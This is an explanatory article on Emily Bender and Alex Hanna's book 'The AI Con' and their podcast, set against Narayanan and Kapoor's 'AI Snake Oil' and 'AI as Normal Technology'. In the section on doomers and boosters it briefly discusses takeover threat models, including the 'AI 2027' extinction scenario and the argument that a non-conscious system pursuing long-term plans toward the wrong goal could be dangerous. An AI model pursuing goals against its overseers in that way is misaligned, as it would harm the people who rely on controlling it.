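# "The AI Con": Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's Critique of AI Hype

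## The book, the podcast and their authors

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. It grew out of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast they have hosted since 2022. In both, they argue that companies oversell the products they market as artificial intelligence, and that people get hurt when employers, hospitals or police forces believe the marketing. They call these inflated claims "AI hype", which includes frightening claims, such as that AI may wipe out humanity, as well as optimistic ones.

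Much of the argument concerns large language models, or LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers make one by running a very large amount of text through a program and repeatedly adjusting the program until it gets good at predicting which piece of text, a word or part of one, comes next. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Companies usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Bender and her co-authors nicknamed such models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper.

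Generative AI includes language models and other systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. Language models also make predictions, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "predictive AI" for systems that forecast what a person will do, such as repay a loan or turn up for trial, so that an institution can make a decision about that person. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna divide the field more finely, by the task being automated: making consequential decisions, classifying things (such as matching a face to a photo), recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They prefer to call generative systems "synthetic media machines". They treat "AI" itself as a marketing term that makes a photo-sharpening tool and a chatbot each seem more intelligent by association with the other.

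### Two critics and a long blog post

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Her field bears on the argument because people tend to imagine a mind behind fluent language, and on her account a language model produces fluent language without having a mind. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, and was previously a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team. She asks more often than Bender about work and money, including who labeled the data, whose job gets worse and who profits, though their subjects overlap. The two met online in 2020 and soon joined a group led by the researcher Deb Raji that wrote papers criticizing how the AI field tests its systems and handles its data.

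By Bender and Hanna's account, the podcast grew out of a discussion in April 2022 with Gebru and the researcher Margaret Mitchell about how to answer hype in long documents. Mitchell suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters make terrible science fiction films bearable with a running commentary. A few months later, Bender came across "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google with an estimated reading time of an hour. Rebutting it in writing looked exhausting, so she and Hanna read it aloud on the streaming site Twitch. They expected to need one session but needed three, and then continued with other texts.

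The format has changed little. The hosts put a text on the screen, read it out a passage at a time and stop wherever something strikes them as wrong or silly, while listeners add jokes and corrections in a live chat. They also check the sources, and "always read the footnotes" is one of the show's slogans. Episodes end with "Fresh AI Hell", a run of short news items, which Hanna often introduces with an improvised song. In *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped*, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2025) call the enterprise "ridicule as praxis". They had logged 1,149 items from 2025 for the closing segment and covered 190 of them on air. The podcast has been downloaded over 230,000 times, according to DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* page.

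The hosts openly say that they go after the worst material they can find. This makes for a good show, but the papers they discuss aren't a representative sample. The hosts can establish that a particular paper is bad, but listeners can't judge how common bad papers are from the podcast, however many episodes they hear.

### One episode up close: will an LLM take your job?

In *An LLM Says LLMs Can Do Your Job*, Bender and Hanna (2024) challenged two forecasts about work that the business press had repeated widely. Both forecasts are public, so readers can consult them to judge how good the hosts' criticism is apart from the jokes.

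In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated how much American work language models could speed up. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The study used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations into some 19,000 tasks. A task counted as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. Tasks the model could speed up by itself got full weight, and tasks that would need extra software built around the model got half. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. The study made headlines for finding that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least half.

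The episode's title comes from the use of GPT-4 as a rater. Bender called the resulting ratings fabricated data, since GPT-4 has no records of how long anybody's tasks take. Her complaint is fair, but the paper relies on GPT-4's ratings less than the episode's title suggests. Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their primary results, and the two sets are close, with an average exposure per occupation of 0.30 from the humans and 0.34 from GPT-4. Hanna caught a problem with the human ratings too. The raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Hanna said they all worked at OpenAI, which is nearly right. They were judging occupations most of them had never worked in, for a study from the company that sells the product. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the group "is not occupationally diverse" and that this may have biased the ratings.

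Bender's best objection is about agreement between raters. When people label data, a careful study reports how often two of them, working separately, chose the same label, and corrects for matches expected by chance. Eloundou and colleagues report how often GPT-4 matched the humans and how often it matched itself under a reworded rubric, but not how often the humans matched each other, a gap that a listener in the chat also spotted. They also don't correct for chance. On whether a language model alone would halve the time a task takes, GPT-4 and the humans agreed for 80.8 percent of tasks. But each side answered yes for only about 15 percent of tasks, and two raters answering at random at that rate would agree about 75 percent of the time. If tasks that need extra software count as well, each side said yes to roughly half, so chance would produce about 50 percent agreement, and the actual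 figure was 82 percent. The objection therefore seriously weakens the narrow measure but has much less effect on the broad one, and the headline numbers blend the two.

Some of the other complaints are weaker. Bender pointed out that a cashier in a casino cage also watches for trouble while cashing checks. She is right, and Eloundou and colleagues grant that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs don't really break down into tasks. She also pointed out that nobody makes a kindergarten more productive by finishing the day at noon, but this objection fails because the paper's rubric counts a task that can't be hurried as unexposed. Her objection to the definition of equal quality is stronger. The definition requires only that the recipient not notice or care that a model helped, so work with a mistake that nobody catches would pass.

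Hanna then made a serious mistake of her own when she told listeners that the OpenAI paper expected about 19 percent of jobs "to be completely replaced". The 19 percent are workers with at least half their tasks exposed, and Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between helping a worker and displacing one. Bender had read the figure out correctly earlier in the hour, but she did not correct Hanna.

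The other forecast came from the bank Goldman Sachs. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), estimated that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work in the US and Europe. They judged 13 of O\*NET's 39 work activities to be exposed, then assumed that AI could do any task in them up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale. Bender rightly objected that nothing ties the scale to what a machine can do. The cutoff is an assumption, and the whole estimate depends on it. The hosts didn't mention that the economists also varied their assumptions, which moved the exposed share of US work between 15 and 35 percent, or that in their baseline, AI would replace 7 percent of US jobs and assist in 63 percent. Hanna instead presented a chart of exposed work as a list of jobs that "could be completely automated".

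Bender caught a clear technical error in the Goldman economists' report. They explain generative AI as a contest between two networks, in which one produces output and the other tries to distinguish it from human-made work. Some image generators were trained this way, but ChatGPT, which the report gives as an example, was not.

Hanna said during the episode that she would love to see a study that asked workers how well these tools could do their jobs. Researchers have since asked workers a similar question, whether they use the tools. *GPTs are GPTs* has held up better than the hosts' verdict, "absolutely unscientific", would suggest. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares its scores with a representative survey of American workers and finds a correlation of 0.73 between an occupation's exposure and the share of its workers who use generative AI, so exposure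 accounts for about half of the variation between occupations. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that exposure also strongly predicts use in European workplaces, and the result holds when the OpenAI paper's human ratings are used without GPT-4's. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) calls *GPTs are GPTs* the field's dominant benchmark but proposes a replacement that tracks observed use somewhat better.

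In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, checked the scores against its own usage records. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97 percent of the tasks it saw people doing with Claude as feasible, compared with only about half of all tasks. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the surveys support the same conclusion. This evidence doesn't prove that the work takes half the time or is done well. The hosts' criticism of how the scores were produced still stands, but made-up scores would not match workers' later behavior so closely.

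The evidence so far is more favorable to Bender and Hanna on job losses. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, only tentative signs of slower hiring among workers aged 22 to 25. Goldman Sachs itself now expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers if it is widely adopted, mostly temporarily, and doubts that employment will fall much over the next decade.

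### The book

Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on May 13, 2025, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain nine days later. The book has seven chapters and 288 pages. After an introduction to hype, Bender and Hanna discuss the idea of thinking machines, then work, then medicine and social services, then art, journalism and science. Chapter 6 treats predictions that AI will destroy humanity and predictions that it will save humanity as two forms of the same error. The last chapter is about what readers can do.

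Bender and Hanna say they want to make the public, and decision-makers "at all levels", resistant to hype, so that people stop buying and adopting things that do harm. They also hope to "inhibit the next tech bubble". They wrote the preface in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of the current bubble, so the chatbots available to them were those of two years ago.

Reviews were mixed, but mostly favorable in the general press. Steven Poole in the Guardian liked the book's myth-busting and its account of synthetic text's effect on public life. Kirkus Reviews valued the catalog of concrete risks, while Publishers Weekly objected to the reliance on anecdotes. Jerry Lawson, writing for the law-library site LLRX, found "snark over substance" and too little on possible benefits, and recommended Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* as the more careful book. Matthew Adelstein, on his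 blog Bentham's Bulldog, attacked *The AI Con*'s account of what AI systems can do.

### What the podcast goes after now

Bender and Hanna returned to the job forecasts in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?* (2025), where they criticized Senate Democrats who had warned that automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs and had used ChatGPT to produce the number. The podcast's *Working 9 to Hype* (August 2026) is about chief executives who blame layoffs on AI. Bender and Hanna see this explanation as cover for discrimination and for turning steady jobs into gig work.

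Recent episodes of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 deal less with research papers and more with executives and politicians. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) critiques essays on "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. A month earlier, the hosts had discussed the announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, had already arrived. The hosts still spend an hour at a time on narrower subjects. *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026) has a guest from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, on what goes wrong when large companies move into Indigenous language technology, and *Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots* (2026) critiques "AI coaches" for football teams.

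*Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, the November 16, 2026, episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, came two weeks after US elections in which voters in many places rejected data centers. Bender and Hanna complain that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" advocates, whom the hosts call grifters. They also discuss a permitting bill that critics describe as a giveaway to data center builders, and an Anthropic post titled "When AI Builds Itself".

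## Bender and Hanna's case that AI is a con

The "con" in the book's title is a confidence trick. Bender and Hanna argue that companies win trust by calling their products intelligent, and that other people are harmed when the products don't deserve that trust.

### One name for five kinds of automation

Bender and Hanna argue that the con starts with the name "AI". Calculators far outdo people at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI. Companies keep the label for products that sell better if customers think they resemble a person. In *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Bender traces this use to the 1955 grant proposal in which the computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term. McCarthy and his colleagues needed one name for varied projects, including programming languages and artificial neurons. It had to appeal to a funder and distinguish the projects from cybernetics, a neighboring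 field.

Bender and Hanna prefer to talk about automation rather than AI, and to ask what exactly a system automates. Their five kinds of automation are decisions, classification, recommendation, transcription or translation, and generation. A single kind can include very different uses. Classification, for example, covers both finding all the photos of Grandma and matching a security-camera image to a database of driver's licenses.

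Naming the task makes a sales claim testable. In a 2025 interview with the Voices of VR podcast, Bender applied this approach to Hippocratic AI, a company that advertised "nurses" for nine dollars an hour. The product takes in something a patient said and outputs chatbot text. Described that way, it is not a nurse, and a hospital can ask how often the text is right. A claim of "intelligence" can't be tested this way. Hanna compares general-purpose AI benchmarks to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world and finds that a door marked "everything else" leads outside.

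Bender complains in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) that biologists' success with protein-folding models makes chatbots harder to criticize because both are called "AI", though the protein models, unlike the chatbots, came from carefully built datasets.

Matthew Adelstein, in his review *"The AI Con" Con*, replies that a word can lack a precise definition and still refer to something real, as "explosion" does. He is right, so the lack of a definition is no proof that AI can't exist. But the practical point still holds, because a hospital can't judge a chatbot by how well another system predicts proteins. Bender's claim in January 2026 that the systems sold as AI are all separate and purpose-built is weaker, since people now ask a single chatbot to translate a letter, rank job applications and write a poem. The five kinds are better understood as tasks than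 as machines, and each task still needs its own test.

### Form without meaning

Bender's case against chatbots in particular goes back to a paper she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. In the late 2010s, computer scientists had begun claiming that language models understand text, and Koller suggested settling the debate in print. (It did not, she told Voices of VR, end the supply of people who wanted to argue with her.)

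In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker could use *e* to convey. They define understanding as recovering *i* from *e*, which takes more than knowing the conventional meaning of the words. For example, when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to work out from the situation that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

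Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain expressions but not the intents behind them. They conclude that it can't learn how the two are related, however much text it gets, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O has no idea what a coconut is, so he repeats something B used to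 say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and O can't help. GPT-2, then a leading language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

By the paper's definition, O doesn't understand English even while his answers pass. The paper also predicts that his answers will eventually fail, because people keep thinking of new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. A reader could accept the definition but doubt the prediction, since O might find patterns general enough to handle messages he has never seen.

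Bender and Koller also limit their own argument. They grant that a system could learn some meaning if its data paired text with photos or other evidence of what speakers meant. For example, they accept that a learner could learn part of what Java code means if it were built to use the tests often included in public code, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. They even call what language models learn from plain text a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". As Adelstein complains, *The AI Con* concentrates on text prediction and neglects the later training in which developers reward a model for good answers. A chatbot with that training, or with images in its data, is no longer a language model in the 2020 paper's sense, so the paper's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it.

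A year later, Bender applied the same reasoning to readers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that people find a model's output coherent because understanding a text always involves guessing what its writer believes, wants and assumes the reader knows. Readers do this automatically, even for strangers, and they do it for synthetic text too, although the model has no intent for them to find. The paper describes the model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by the odds of their occurring together, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender and her co-authors worried about people who would read such text without knowing where it came from. Bender later told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that she hadn't expected people to read it happily when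 they did know.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that played a psychotherapist by turning what its users typed into questions. He chose the role because a therapist who does this can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world. People formed attachments to the program even when they knew what it was. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who spent much of the rest of his life criticizing AI. Bender and Hanna see themselves as continuing his work against companies with far more money. Bender points out that a chatbot doesn't have to call itself "I" and does so because its designers decided it should.

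A chatbot can lack communicative intent and still give correct answers, as a calculator does. Bender makes a much stronger claim. According to a 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon, she told an audience in 2024 that a model's correct outputs are correct by pure chance, and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball. If that were so, models would do no better on well-documented questions than on obscure ones. Human writing contains a good deal of information about the world, and a system that tracks patterns in that writing picks some of it up. The modest version of the claim is easier to defend and is enough for the next step in the argument: fluent text gives readers an unwarranted sense that it is reliable.

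### From overselling to harm

Bender and Hanna find the same chain of events again and again. Someone oversells an automated system, people use it as if the claims were true, and then they or others get hurt.

In 2017 a Palestinian man posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated the caption as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli authorities arrested him without asking anyone who could read Arabic.

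In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Facial recognition software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driver's license to a frame of surveillance video from a theft two years earlier. The detectives admitted the mistake only after Williams held the printed frame up next to his face. Three years later, another false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched.

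Steven Schwartz, a lawyer suing an airline in 2023, asked ChatGPT for precedents and cited them in a brief. The airline's lawyers couldn't find some of the cases. When the judge asked for the opinions, Schwartz handed in excerpts. He eventually admitted that he had trusted ChatGPT, and the court fined him and his co-counsel.

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, and promoted it as able to summarize papers, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists shared examples of its fabrications, including fake citations, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

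These cases support the middle of the chain best, since police officers and a lawyer did trust output that they could have checked. The evidence for the two ends is patchier. Meta clearly oversold Galactica, but its users caught the problem quickly, and Bender and Hanna name no victim. The Facebook case has a victim, but they don't say that anyone had told the police to treat a social network's translations as evidence. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" fits the whole chain better, because the product's name itself oversells it. Elon Musk announced its general availability on Thanksgiving Day 2022, and within hours a Tesla in that mode was involved in an eight-car crash on the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge.

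All of these cases date from 2023 or earlier. They also can't show how often such harm happens, or whether people would have done better without the software. Adelstein makes this complaint about the book's discussion of chatbot therapy, which reports bad advice and leaves out good advice.

Bender and Hanna concede that not every story fits. Apps that "undress" people in photos, which they also discuss, do harm by working as advertised, and Narayanan and Kapoor sort harms by whether the product does so. Where a story doesn't fit, Bender and Hanna say, the harm is mostly either diffuse or undocumented. This rule is convenient because it leaves little room for oversold products that hurt nobody, and there must be many of those.

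Bender and Hanna accept some uses of machine learning if the task is well defined, the testing is thorough and the training data is appropriate. Their examples are spell-checkers that catch a correctly spelled word used in the wrong place and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan to examine most closely. Bender told KQED that automatic transcription can be fine too, because a journalist can check the transcript against the recording. She sees no reasonable use for chatbots. She objects to their harm to workers and the environment, and argues that a person who asks a chatbot a medical question never sees whether the answer came from the Mayo Clinic or a television doctor, and never comes across the forum where other patients are discussing the same illness.

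Checking is a sensible standard, but it allows more uses of chatbots than Bender wants. A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes, much as a journalist can replay a recording. When people tell Bender that they check the output, she asks how much time they spend on it and how serious a mistake would be. She is right to ask, though some users can answer both questions well.

### Jobs that get worse

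Bender and Hanna doubt that AI will take most people's jobs but expect it to make those jobs "a lot shittier" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). In Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Hanna said that the tools seldom replace a whole job. Instead, managers imagine that the tools can replace many of its tasks, lay people off on that basis, and then bring them back as gig workers or find someone cheaper elsewhere in the supply chain. This can happen even if the software can't do the work, as long as managers believe that it can or find it useful to say so. Bender thinks that some executives have been taken in, while others want an excuse for layoffs they had already planned.

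Sometimes the AI that replaces a worker is itself partly operated by people. Hanna cites Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its chief executive admitted that humans were operating the cars remotely 2 to 4 percent of the time. The book has a section called "AI Is Always People", but Adelstein replies that examples like this show only that the claim is sometimes true.

He also raises a more serious problem. The book says that language models are useless and that they are taking writers' work, and he asks how both can be true. The essay in The Philosophical Salon makes the same objection using the book's own examples of translators and illustrators who lost commissions, film studios that used image generators in place of concept artists, and newsrooms that dismissed editors. The essay argues that nobody would want the output if it were garbage.

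Bender and Hanna reply, in their summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, that the systems "perform well enough for careers to be cut short" and for employers to rehire the same workers at a fraction of their old pay. The person who buys the software usually doesn't have to live with the result. A publisher who replaces a translator saves the fee at once, while the reader gets a worse book. Bender mentions coding boot camps that laid off their teachers and gave students access to ChatGPT instead. Some students left, since they could have asked ChatGPT without paying tuition.

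Treating "works" as relative to a purpose removes the contradiction, but then Bender and Hanna can't also say that the software simply doesn't work. If it produces passable text cheaply, it works for someone who wants that. If jobs are being lost because managers are buying on promises alone, many managers should eventually give up and rehire people at proper wages, whereas if the output is good enough for the purpose, the jobs won't come back. The employment figures so far fit the claim that AI isn't replacing most jobs. Whether it is making jobs worse is harder to measure, and for that Bender and Hanna rely mainly on individual cases, such as the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly to avoid becoming low-paid minders of scriptwriting software.

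### Neither doomers nor boosters

The book opens at a 2023 Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as math, and as a distraction from the harm already done to people like Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match.

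In chapter 6 they reject both "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "boosters", who expect abundance. Bender says both groups believe AI is real, imminent, inevitable and enormously powerful, and disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. Both views make AI's sellers look powerful. She adds that the two groups talk mostly to each other and cite blog posts and company papers that no independent reviewer has examined. One of the two endings in the scenario *AI 2027* is human extinction. Hanna told KQED that its lead author works at OpenAI, but he had left the company in 2024.

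The observation about the shared premise is fair, but people who disagree about everything else can agree on something true, and a company can profit from a correct warning. Adelstein objects that the chapter describes the feared scenario as machines becoming "sentient" enough to have preferences of their own, whereas people who worry about AI have said many times that consciousness isn't required. A system that carries out long-term plans toward the wrong goal could be dangerous without being conscious.

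The reasons Adelstein quotes from chapter 6 don't answer this. Bender and Hanna write there that AI doesn't work for most people on Earth, that it has no clear definition, that mass automation is undesirable, and that no solid evidence puts current research on a path to general intelligence. Only the last bears on the danger, because it denies that anyone will build a capable enough system, conscious or not. The dispute is therefore about capabilities, and arguments about meaning and minds can't settle it. Bender and Hanna also object to research on "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because they think it assumes that AI development is inevitable. Adelstein replies that people can plan for bioweapons without believing that anyone is bound to make them.

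### Questions, rules, ridicule and refusal

Chapter 7, on what readers can do, begins with questions anyone can ask about a product. HASTAC's *CBR* (2026) lists them in a review of the chapter: what does it automate, how was it evaluated, who benefits, who gets hurt, and what can they do about it? Bender and Hanna take a seller's refusal to provide this information as a sign of pure hype. They also treat describing the software in human terms as a warning sign. In her 2026 lecture, Bender adds another question: does the input contain enough information to produce an accurate output? A photo of a face doesn't reveal whether the person is a criminal, so no amount of computing will make a criminality detector work from one.

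The chapter also proposes many regulations and public measures, including support for libraries. Bender and Hanna want developers to disclose their training data, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a model suits a given use. They also want artists to get credit, pay and a right of consent. Hanna told Voices of VR that the European Union's AI Act has some good provisions but makes exceptions for biometric surveillance and the treatment of refugees.

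Bender and Hanna intend the book's ridicule to help readers in the same way it helps listeners of their podcast. Bender says that many people feel alone in workplaces where everyone else seems infatuated with the technology, and that laughing at it helps them find each other.

That prepares people for strategic refusal, the political choice not to use or accept automation, whether alone or with others. Bender and Hanna take inspiration from feminist movements and from the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Bender argues that each refusal makes the next one easier, both for the person refusing and for others. She also wants people to say what they are defending when they refuse, such as accountability, human connection and proper credit for artists.

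The Philosophical Salon's essay asks, "refusal in favour of what?" It argues that if AI is already changing work, schools and health care, people who merely abstain leave the decisions to others. It proposes fighting instead for public, open-source models, taxes on technology companies and protection for workers. Bender and Hanna propose narrow tools that communities help to design, but the essay criticises this alternative as far too modest given what general-purpose models can already do for people.

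Marc Schroeder, a computer scientist who reviewed the book for CAUT, the Canadian association of university teachers, is much more sympathetic but still finds its remedies weak. He writes that governments want AI adoption, and that pointing out hype won't change their minds without strong unions, which the book mentions only in passing, except when it praises the Hollywood strikes of 2023. Those strikes suggest an answer to the essay's question. The writers had enough leverage to refuse together, which an employee whose boss insists on a chatbot doesn't have alone. They used it to win a contract that limits how studios can use AI but lets writers use it themselves if the studio agrees.

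## Narayanan and Kapoor's view that generative AI works

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer who went to Princeton for a PhD, think generative AI is a real advance that companies have rolled out carelessly. They expect nearly everyone who works with information to want to use AI. They became well known for attacking AI hype, but they think the worst of it concerns software that predicts what people will do.

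Narayanan and Kapoor's project began with a 2019 talk in which Narayanan called much of what companies sell as AI "snake oil", and the slides went viral. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask readers to imagine a world whose only word for bikes, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle". People there argue about whether vehicles are bad for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. Bender and Hanna make nearly the same complaint about the name "AI". Narayanan and Kapoor add that progress in chatbots is no evidence that hiring software works. By the same logic, chatbots can't be judged by the failures of hiring software.

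### Why predictions about people fail

*AI Snake Oil* defines snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". Narayanan used a narrower definition a year earlier. He told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that he meant AI that doesn't work at all, which excluded products that only fall short of their hype, as some generative AI does.

One of the book's cases comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65. Companies that provide it use software to predict how long a patient will need care, and for one 85-year-old woman the software predicted 17 days. After 17 days she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying.

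Narayanan and Kapoor expect such errors because the data leave out much of what matters. They describe three defendants who are the same age and have the same number of past offenses and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is deeply remorseful, one is innocent, and one is eager to finish the crime. Software that uses only those facts has to give all three the same risk score.

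People also change their behavior in response to a prediction. One proposed system would have given kidneys first to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. This would have favored younger patients, so people whose kidneys failed early would have had a better chance of a transplant, weakening the incentive to look after their kidneys. Patients and doctors took part in the design, and the designers dropped the idea. Hiring software is also easy to influence. In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray reports Narayanan's account of software that scores applicants' personalities from 30-second videos. When testers added a bookshelf to the background of the same video, the score changed radically.

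The institutions that buy the software make things worse by applying it to people unlike those in its training data and ignoring instructions in the fine print to have a person supervise it. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a critical review of the book, retells two of the book's larger cases. In the Netherlands, false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents brought down the government in 2021. Michigan wrongly collected $21 million between 2013 and 2015 because of automated decisions.

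Bender and Hanna give an example that supports the same argument. In August 2020, thousands of British students who couldn't sit their A-level exams got grades from an algorithm that took into account their schools' past results. No one can tell from those results which of the current students worked hard. After protests outside the prime minister's residence, the authorities replaced the grades with teachers' assessments.

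In *A new book tackles AI hype*, Quill quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their book that predictive AI "will likely never work" because human behavior is so hard to predict. Narayanan was more careful in *‘AI Snake Oil’*, a Princeton Engineering interview, where he said that people should be skeptical of predictive AI but that this didn't mean never using it.

The careful version is better, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows. In 2013 the insurer Allstate designed software to raise prices without losing too many customers. It produced what their book calls a "suckers list" of people facing dramatic increases. People over 62 were heavily overrepresented, possibly because they shop around less. Narayanan and Kapoor call this morally reprehensible but think it would probably have raised revenue. If so, the predictions were good enough for Allstate, because software can find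 patterns across many customers even when it predicts individuals poorly.

Narayanan's comparison of bail software to a coin flip is also loose. He puts the accuracy of these tools at under 70 percent, which may still be well above 50. A coin flip is also a poor baseline, because if 70 percent of defendants would turn up for trial, a program that predicted "will turn up" for everybody would be right 70 percent of the time. The more relevant comparison is with judges, who can't read remorse reliably either. Limits on prediction apply to human predictions too, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they suggest partial lotteries for jobs, research grants and college places. Their separate complaint about accountability applies less easily to judges, because a defendant can at least ask a judge for reasons.

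### Useful, unreliable and oversold

Narayanan and Kapoor call generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable" but describe the products as immature, unreliable and easy to misuse. In October 2024, in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they compared the release of generative AI to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw at the same time. They still thought the technology was useful to essentially every knowledge worker.

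Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Bender that chatbots don't understand language, according to The New Republic's account of the book, and they call some of the output "automated bullshit". But they think that a model forms internal representations of the world during training and that these help it do useful things, which would mean a chatbot's right answers aren't luck.

Narayanan's favorite evidence that generative AI works is a game about fractions that he made for his daughter with an AI app generator. They played with it for about 15 minutes. This is a good use partly because he knows fractions and can see at once whether the game gets them right. As an example of the dangers, Narayanan gives AI-generated guides to foraging for mushrooms. People buy these guides because they can't tell which mushrooms are safe, so they can't spot the errors.

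Since then, the pair have tried to measure unreliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they co-wrote on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed at eight tasks out of ten. If one always fails at the same two, users can learn to do those themselves, but if the other's failures vary from run to run, users have to check everything.

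### From snake oil to normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology people can stay in charge of, not a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. They offer this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

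The argument depends on technologies spreading slowly. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, uses law to illustrate the three stages. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Firms still have to learn what to trust, and courts and regulators may have to change their rules. AI as Normal Technology's September 2025 guide to the essay gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

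The guide argues that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, so society has many chances to shape them even if the models improve fast. Neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should therefore count as evidence for or against the theory. This makes the theory hard to test with news about models, but it includes some predictions that could fail. One is that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

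In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the educator and critic Watters (2026) argues that AI still doesn't work as advertised and asks what changed between the book and the essay. The two differ less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor already thought well of generative AI in the book, and they look further ahead in the essay. Watters also takes "normal" to imply the old story that technology inevitably brings progress and people must surrender to it. That is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose core premises include rejecting technological determinism.

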